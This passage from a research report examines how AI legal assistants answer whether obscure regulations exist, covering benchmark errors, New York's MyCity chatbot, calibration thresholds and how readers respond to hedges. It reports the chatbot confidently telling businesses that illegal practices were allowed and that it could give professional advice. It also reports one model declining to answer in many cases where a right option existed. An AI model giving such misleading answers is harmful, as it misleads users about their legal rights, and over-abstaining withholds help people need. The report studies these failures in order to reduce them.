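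These omissions are less surprising given how some of the answer key was made. For certain topics, the survey lists only the states that have a special provision. Hariri and Ho turned these lists into yes-or-no questions for every state and marked unlisted states as "no". This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to a survey that experts had spent months compiling. The lawyers had to find the same idea under different names in 50 codes, sometimes in a definition or a cross-reference, and any provision they missed became a false "no" in the answer key.

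The key's errors also affect models' scores, because a model lost a mark for correctly saying "yes" to one of the 135 provisions and gained one for saying "no". Training a model on the uncorrected key would therefore reward false denials. Afane and colleagues made a full correction only for STARA. In a smaller check of three questions, seven of STARA's nine apparent false positives were real provisions, compared with three of eight for Lexis+ AI and five of 47 for Westlaw AI. Most of Westlaw AI's extra "yes" answers were therefore probably wrong.

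STARA's own "no" answers were harder to check because they came with no citation. Of its 69 misses, 24 came from two questions on which states word their rules very differently. The keyword filter had probably removed some of those provisions before the language model could read them. Other misses occurred because STARA searched only statutes. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on whether claimants may look for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents. The answer "no" was therefore wrong for those states, though it would have been accurate to report that STARA had found no such rule in their statutes.

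A provision can also exist in the code without being in force. Michigan's code still contains a formula for weekly benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and STARA counted it as a "yes". Many of its 44 reasoning errors were like this. The questions did not say whether expired rules should count, so some of these errors come from the questions as much as from the tool.

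Nobody rechecked the cases in which both STARA and the government's lawyers found nothing. A method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations gives a rough idea of how many rules both missed. STARA found 135 rules that the lawyers missed, the lawyers found 69 that STARA missed, and the published scores imply that both found about 570. If the two searches missed rules independently, both missed about 16 more (135 × 69 / 570). The real number is probably higher, because oddly worded provisions are hard for both lawyers and software to find.

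### Other tests of legal questions

Housing law is similarly hard to search. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built a set of 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the statutes that support the answer. The questions and answers come from a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers had compiled. For another 9,297 questions, the team had answers but could not identify a supporting statute in its collection, so nobody can use those questions to test whether a search finds the right law.

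Two standard search programs looked for the supporting statutes among the laws of the right state. BM25, which matches keywords, put at least one of them in its top ten results for 41% of the questions, and E5-large, which compares meanings, did so for 51%. In the worked example, if a search with 51% recall found nothing, there would still be a 25% chance that the rule exists. Keyword search probably did so badly because the questions share few words with the statutes that answer them. BM25's recall rose by about ten points when a language model first identified the legal issues in the question and added them to the query.

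Although the searches were poor, retrieved passages raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 23.5 points, to about 72%. Without them, its answers were about as accurate as a coin toss, so answers from memory were of very little use, as in LaborBench.

How well a model remembers the relevant law also depends on where the user lives. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) gave three models from late 2024 the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. The models had to name a law that applied and summarise it, and two lawyers checked the summaries. The summaries contained errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. All 32 answers that cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment law.

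The models could also reply that no written law applied. They did so in 86 of the 900 answers, and 75 of those came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lawyers labelled these replies but did not check whether they were true, and the published error rates count them as free of error, which lowers Gemini's rate the most. Its overall error rate was 53%, about the same as GPT-4o's 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%. Among the answers that named a law, Gemini's error rate was 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude. Some of Gemini's 75 denials may have been right, but it misdescribed the laws it named so often that its denials are weak evidence that no law existed.

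AI legal assistants also make the opposite error of accepting a rule that doesn't exist. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combined a search program with a language model on questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it.

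A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, some with false premises. On the false-premise questions about the GDPR, the two systems that used GPT-5 gave answers with at least one unsupported claim 31% and 23% of the time. On those about the civil code, the figures were 32% and 39%. The systems that used the older GPT-4 had lower rates, between 7% and 23%, but part of the difference may come from GPT-5's longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. The measure also counts any unsupported claim, so it doesn't show how often a system accepted the false premise.

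The right answer to the registry question is "no", and an assistant can fully support it because the GDPR is a single document that software can read in full. The closed-world assumption is reasonable there. It would fail if the user asked whether a company has to register its assessments anywhere in Europe, since another EU law or a national law might require it.

### When the model has the rule in front of it

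Few published studies test whether 2026 models can tell if a little-known rule exists. Simpson and colleagues tested a related task, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models received the full text of the rules and had to decide whether someone qualified under them. The rules had exceptions to their exceptions, such as an exemption from a requirement that another condition could cancel. The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing a rule-based alternative to language models, so they have an interest in finding errors.

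In March 2026, Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. All seven errors were false denials, in which the model rejected someone who qualified. Simpson and colleagues reran each of those cases ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 runs. The other models' errors in that first round of tests were also false denials.

Deciding whether someone qualifies is like deciding whether a rule exists, because one valid route is enough for a "yes" but a "no" requires ruling out every route. The researchers suggest that some of the models stopped checking once the main route had failed. They then prompted Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, which made it more likely to say "yes" but no better at telling the cases apart. False denials fell from seven to four, but the model now also accepted 20 people who didn't qualify, and its accuracy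 dropped from 90% to 65%.

By April, most of the errors had disappeared. Opus 4.6 was wrong in only 1.5% of the spacecraft cases, though its name was the same and no update had been announced. The false denials therefore did not reflect a lasting limit on what such models can do. A published error rate may also not describe the model people are using a month later.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

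In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to answer this kind of question for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the chatbot was getting basic rules wrong.

Some of the errors made by the city's chatbot were false denials. When The Markup, a news outlet, asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot answered without any sign of doubt, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." As Quartz pointed out, the city states on its own website that discriminating against these tenants has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

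Patrick Tyrrell, a tenants' lawyer, asked New York City's AI chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and it answered with a firm "no". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) includes this among the chatbot's bad answers. The Markup's reporters asked the chatbot the same question twice, in the same words, and both replies were very different from the one Tyrrell got. They thought the city might have been changing the system in the meantime.

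The chatbot also gave false "yes" answers. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops that they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. These answers deny that a rule exists, because "yes, you may" implies that no law forbids it. Whether a denial appears as "yes" or "no" depends on how the user words the question, so counting only "no" answers would miss some of the denials that matter most to a business owner.

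The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but the chatbot still told a reporter that businesses could use it for professional advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city also improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and its web page sent visitors to the city's main website.

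## Showing uncertainty in answers about obscure regulations

New York's chatbot carried a general warning, but tenants can't tell which answers are doubtful when every answer has the same warning. A developer who can't retrain a model can still check for signs of doubt before the user sees an answer. The developer then has to decide which cases to send to a person, and how to word an answer when there isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

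### Asking the opposite question

A program can check whether a model favours the word "no" by rewording the question. If an assistant answers "no" to the Mississippi tax question, the program asks in a new conversation, "Is it false that Mississippi lets claimants have state income tax withheld?" If the answer is "no" again, the two answers contradict each other, and the program shouldn't present either to the claimant as a finding.

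The same check works with probabilities. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ask a model how likely a statement is to be true, ask the same about its negation, and average five replies to each. The two averages should add up to 100%. If a model gives 20% to "Mississippi offers the option" and 30% to "Mississippi does not offer the option", it tends to reject whichever statement it is given.

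Hasan and colleagues paired "Is it true that" with "Is it false that" in some of their questions because a negative question can sound like a request for agreement.

The check can reveal that a model prefers a particular word, but it can't detect a firmly held false belief. A model that wrongly believes Mississippi has no such option will answer "no" and then "yes", and pass. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a variant with the same weakness, in which the model explains a claim first on the assumption that it is true and then on the assumption that it is false. A model that knows Australia's capital should name Canberra both times, but a model with a firm false belief about the capital would be just as consistent.

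Recent models are fairly consistent on easy questions. Meyer and colleagues asked two of them how likely an answer was to be wrong, subtracted the reply from 100%, and compared the result with the models' confidence that the same answer was right. The two figures differed by an average of 4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and 7 for Claude Sonnet 5. The questions were trivia, and none of these experiments measured how many false denials about regulations the check would catch.

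### Second opinions

A program can also show the model its finished answer and ask for the probability that the answer is right. For Claude Sonnet 5, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the confidence stated with the answer (an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.94). For DeepSeek Flash, it separated them less well (0.92 against 0.96) and was too low, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right. These differences are uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors.

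Kumaran and colleagues found that the separate step adds some information. Four models rated their earlier answers on a ten-level scale, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than answer probability did, but they helped predict which questions the models would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability. Putting the answer in a user message before asking for a rating, as described earlier, should reduce the model's bias toward its own answers.

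The separate step can be a check of the evidence instead of the answer. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model calculated people's tax from descriptions of their circumstances. It declined when facts were missing, but when the researchers inserted a contradiction, it still returned the original figure in 63% to 76% of cases. The researchers therefore also asked the model, as a separate task, to flag missing or contradictory facts. For a regulatory question, the equivalent would be to ask the model whether the retrieved passages settle the question before asking it for an answer.

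Sampling several answers detects guesses but misses errors that the model repeats. It was the weakest signal Meyer and colleagues tested, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Sonnet 5. Averaging it with stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested language models on 5,314 excerpts from U.S. court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five options stated what the earlier case had held, or say that none did. In 1,670 excerpts, Demir had replaced the right option with a similar statement from another case, so none was correct. Six general-purpose models still picked one of the five in 38% to 86% of these excerpts, depending on the model.

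Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six, only if it matched that of a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of the excerpts to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. But it also raised the share of excerpts sent to a person when the right option was available from 3.0% to 12.7%. The reviewers' real workload would be larger, because the 12.7% leaves out referrals where no option was right, which the scoring counts as successes.

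This is good evidence that disagreement between models is a useful warning in legal work. But the errors it caught were citations to the wrong authority, which resemble a false "yes". Two models that have not learned a little-known rule could easily agree on a false "no".

### Setting a threshold for referral

Each of these checks can produce a score, and a developer needs a threshold below which a person takes over. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, derives it from costs. If an error costs *C*<sub>err</sub> and a review costs *C*<sub>rev</sub>, the system should answer only when its confidence *c* satisfies

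$$c\ \ge\ 1-\frac{C_{\text{rev}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

If a wrong "no" costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold for "no" is 90%. A wrong "yes" is easier to discover, and if it costs only four times as much as a review, the threshold for "yes" is 75%. Demir knows of no measurement of these costs in legal research, so whoever deploys the system has to choose them.

The formula assumes that the model is well calibrated. To check this, the developer needs questions from the same field with answers that lawyers have verified. Suppose the developer will accept an error rate of at most 10%, and the model gives 400 answers with a confidence of 80% or more:

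| Answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit on the true error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 80% or more | 400 | 21 | 5% | 7% |
| "Yes", at 80% or more | 300 | 9 | 3% | 5% |
| "No", at 80% or more | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| "No", at 95% or more | 60 | 1 | 2% | 8% |

A threshold of 80% is safe for "yes" answers, but the developer would have to raise it to 95% for "no" answers. Looking at all the answers together hides this difference, because 80% looks safe overall. The developer then needs to test the chosen thresholds on new questions, because results on the questions used to choose them look too good. Demir, for example, set thresholds using 30% of the excerpts and reported results for the other 70%.

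To be 95% confident that at most 5% of "no" answers are wrong, a developer needs a sample of at least 59 of them with no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. For a limit of 10%, the minimum is 29.

A confidence threshold set on general trivia may fail on legal questions for two reasons. The same confidence can correspond to a different error rate in law, where *I-CALM* (2026) found GPT-4o mini notably worse calibrated than in most other subjects. Legal questions may also include a larger share of hard ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set one threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard science questions, with an error limit of 10%. When they raised the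 share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty kept both models within the limit in every trial.

A threshold taken from another test can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied thresholds from a broad academic test to the science questions, Llama answered only 29% of them, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. Llama answered 56% when its threshold was set using 100 labelled science questions, and 70% when it was set using 500.

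In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers still kept errors broadly near the target on another. But both collections tested general factual writing, so they were probably more alike than trivia and state benefit law are.

Even with the best threshold, meeting a target error rate can require referring a minimum share of answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that, if every answer is either right or wrong, a system with an error rate *e* must withhold at least (*e* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of its answers to reach a target *t*. In the test described earlier, about 36% of the "no" answers from Lexis+ AI were wrong. To reduce that to 5%, a lawyer would have to withhold at least 33% of them, even if a confidence score identified the wrong ones perfectly.

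### What conformal methods add

Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. It returns every answer that the threshold doesn't rule out, which may be more than one. For a yes-or-no question, the user sees the answer if only one remains, and a human reviewer takes the question if both do.

Suppose the score is a model's probability that a rule exists. The developer scores a set of questions with verified answers. Among those where the rule exists, 90% score at least 15%. Among those where no rule exists, 90% score at most 60%. If a new question scores 10%, that is unusually low for an existing rule, so the method rules out "yes" and answers "no". At 70%, it rules out "no" and answers "yes". At 40%, it can't rule out either answer, so a person decides.

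If new questions resemble the old ones, this wrongly rules out "yes" for at most about 10% of the rules that exist. Claimants need this limit on false denials, but it doesn't limit the share of "no" answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the rules people ask about actually exist.

Saka tested the approach on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicting from the facts whether the court had found a violation. With a target of 95%, the ordinary version gave a single answer in 29% of the cases, but only 86% of those answers were right. This doesn't break the guarantee, because a set with both answers always contains the right one. If 71 of 100 cases get both answers and go to a person, and 4 of the other 29 are wrong, 96% of the sets still contain the right answer.

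A stricter version, with recalibrated scores and separate thresholds for the two outcomes, decided only 14% of the cases and was right in 97% of those. Errors for the rarer outcome, no violation, which made up only about a tenth of the cases, exceeded the target in 46% of the random splits of the data.

Saka works at JudicialMind, a legal AI company. Language models scored only 200 of the cases, and the results for the full set come from a simpler program that uses word frequencies. The study shows that the method can work on legal material, but predicting a court's decision is a different task from finding out whether a rule exists.

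### Four answers instead of two

A referral takes time, and the user needs an accurate answer in the meantime. "Yes" and "no" leave no room for the difference between a rule that the law excludes and a rule that nobody has found. The following scheme, a synthesis of the findings in this and earlier sections, has four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the assistant needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A provision in force that creates the rule, with a citation | "Yes. Section X allows it." |
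| No | A text that excludes the rule, with a citation | "No. Section 421.27 limits this formula to benefit years beginning before October 2000." |
| Nothing found | A completed search, with the sources and their date | "I found no such rule in the state's statutes as of 1 December." |
| Not determined | The reason why the evidence doesn't settle the question | "Section X allows it, but I couldn't tell whether the exception in section Y applies." |

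The "no" in the table is about the expired Michigan benefit formula. The formula's text gives the dates, which justify a firm "no" to the question of whether it applies to a new claim.

Researchers have tested parts of this scheme. In ContractNLI, an older set of legal questions that Demir describes, the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Those labels correspond roughly to the first three outcomes, but for a single document. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, GPT-4o identified 72.1% of the cases in which the documents lacked the necessary evidence. In the other cases, an assistant using GPT-4o could have given an unsupported "yes" or "no".

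Citations help people check a "yes", but the answer can still be wrong. In the main test by Das and colleagues, between 8% and 48% of the answers from legal retrieval systems contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. STARA cited a Michigan section as authority for deducting food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but the section only lets agencies share information. The researchers could find this mistake because STARA gave the citation. Afane and colleagues recommend that legal tools make negative findings equally easy to check. The third outcome is one way to do this, but none of these studies tested the whole scheme or showed it to users.

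An example from their results shows how to rewrite a flat answer. A claimant asks, "Can I get unemployment benefits in Utah if I'm only looking for part-time work?" The assistant searches the statutes and drafts the answer "No."

1. **State what the "no" claims.** It claims that no Utah statute, regulation or agency policy now accepts a search for part-time work.
2. **Look for a text that excludes the rule.** A section requiring every claimant to seek full-time work would support "no". Suppose the assistant finds none. The outcome can't be "no".
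3. **List what the search covered.** It covered the statutes, but not the regulations or the agency's policy documents.
4. **Write the answer with those limits.** "I found no rule accepting a part-time search in Utah's unemployment statutes as of 1 December 2026. I haven't checked the state's regulations or agency policy, which may contain one."
5. **Search the missing sources, or say who can.** If the assistant can't search them, it should direct the claimant to the state agency.

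Utah's rule is in regulations or policy documents, so a search that found them in the fifth step should produce a "yes" with a citation.

The rewritten answer gives no percentage. To calculate a figure such as "88% likely that no rule exists", an assistant would need to know how often such rules exist and how often the search finds them when they do. Without both numbers, it would be making the figure up.

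### Signs that an answer needs a flag

Some features of a question make a false answer more likely, whatever confidence the model reports:

| Sign | Evidence | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| A state or local law | Models made more errors about Sydney's tenancy law than about Australia's national employment law | Name the jurisdiction, or ask for it |
| A recent change or an old provision | Indiana's code still contains a benefit formula for claims filed before July 2012 | Give the date of the text and the period it covers |
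| Exceptions, definitions and cross-references | Government lawyers missed rules that were in definitions or cross-references | Quote the exception, or answer "not determined" |
| Rules outside the statutes | A search of Utah's statutes missed its part-time work rule | Say which kinds of source the search covered |
| An empty search | STARA missed many rules on topics that states word very differently | Search again in other words, then answer "nothing found" |

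The U.S. Department of Labor's survey already records one of these signs by marking a rule "R" if it comes from a regulation and "I" if it comes from an agency's interpretation. *Contract2Plan* (2026) describes similar triggers in a system that reads supply contracts. The system asks a person to confirm a term if no passage supports it, if exceptions or unclear cross-references leave a conflict, or if the system can't determine which dates apply.

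These signs come mainly from studies of where tools went wrong, and those studies don't measure how many errors a warning would prevent. Almost every question about an obscure regulation has at least one of the signs, so if each one triggered a warning, almost every answer would have one. Stating a specific limit, such as "I haven't checked the state's regulations", at least lets the reader know what to do next.

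### How readers respond to doubt

Hedges can make people rely less on wrong answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises, participants answered questions with the help of a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made participants' answers more accurate. They also made participants less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act.

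Where a model hedges seems to matter more than how often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system advised people on moves in a game. People accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often when the advice was hedged, though this result was only just statistically significant. When the model chose its own hedges, people thought it was about as unsure as with the other hedges, but they accepted wrong moves 13.8 points more often and were worse at telling good moves from bad.

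Models' unprompted hedges are a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used people's ratings of hedges to convert them into numbers. On questions about subjects of varying fame, GPT-5 mini's hedges had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC to 0.67, but the model's confidence stated as a number reached 0.79. An application could therefore use the number to decide which answers to hedge, and add the hedges itself.

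Displaying uncertainty in more detail is not always better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word:

- A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers, but no more likely to agree with the model.
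- Scores for each step had the same effects and also made people check other sources less.
- Highlighted words made people agree with the model more.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The drop in checking is especially worrying for legal questions, because a claimant who studies the scores instead of contacting the agency is worse off if the scores are wrong.

Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. Showing low certainty without an explanation reduced their confidence by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

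*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. A "yes" that cites an irrelevant provision could therefore mislead more people than a "yes" alone, unless readers open the link. None of these reader experiments used questions about regulations, so the size of the effects for such questions is unknown.

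Hedging every answer would lose most of the benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the same hedge, a reader has to check all of them to find the errors. If the assistant hedges only 30, including 15 of the wrong ones, the reader can find three quarters of the errors by checking those 30. Hedging every answer may also stop people from acting on the 80 right ones, given what Kim and colleagues found.

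The same problem arises when a model abstains too readily. Before training on Demir's task, Qwen3-8B picked a wrong option in only 22% of the excerpts where none was right, the lowest rate of any model in the study. But it also answered "none of these" in 58% of the excerpts where one of the options was right.
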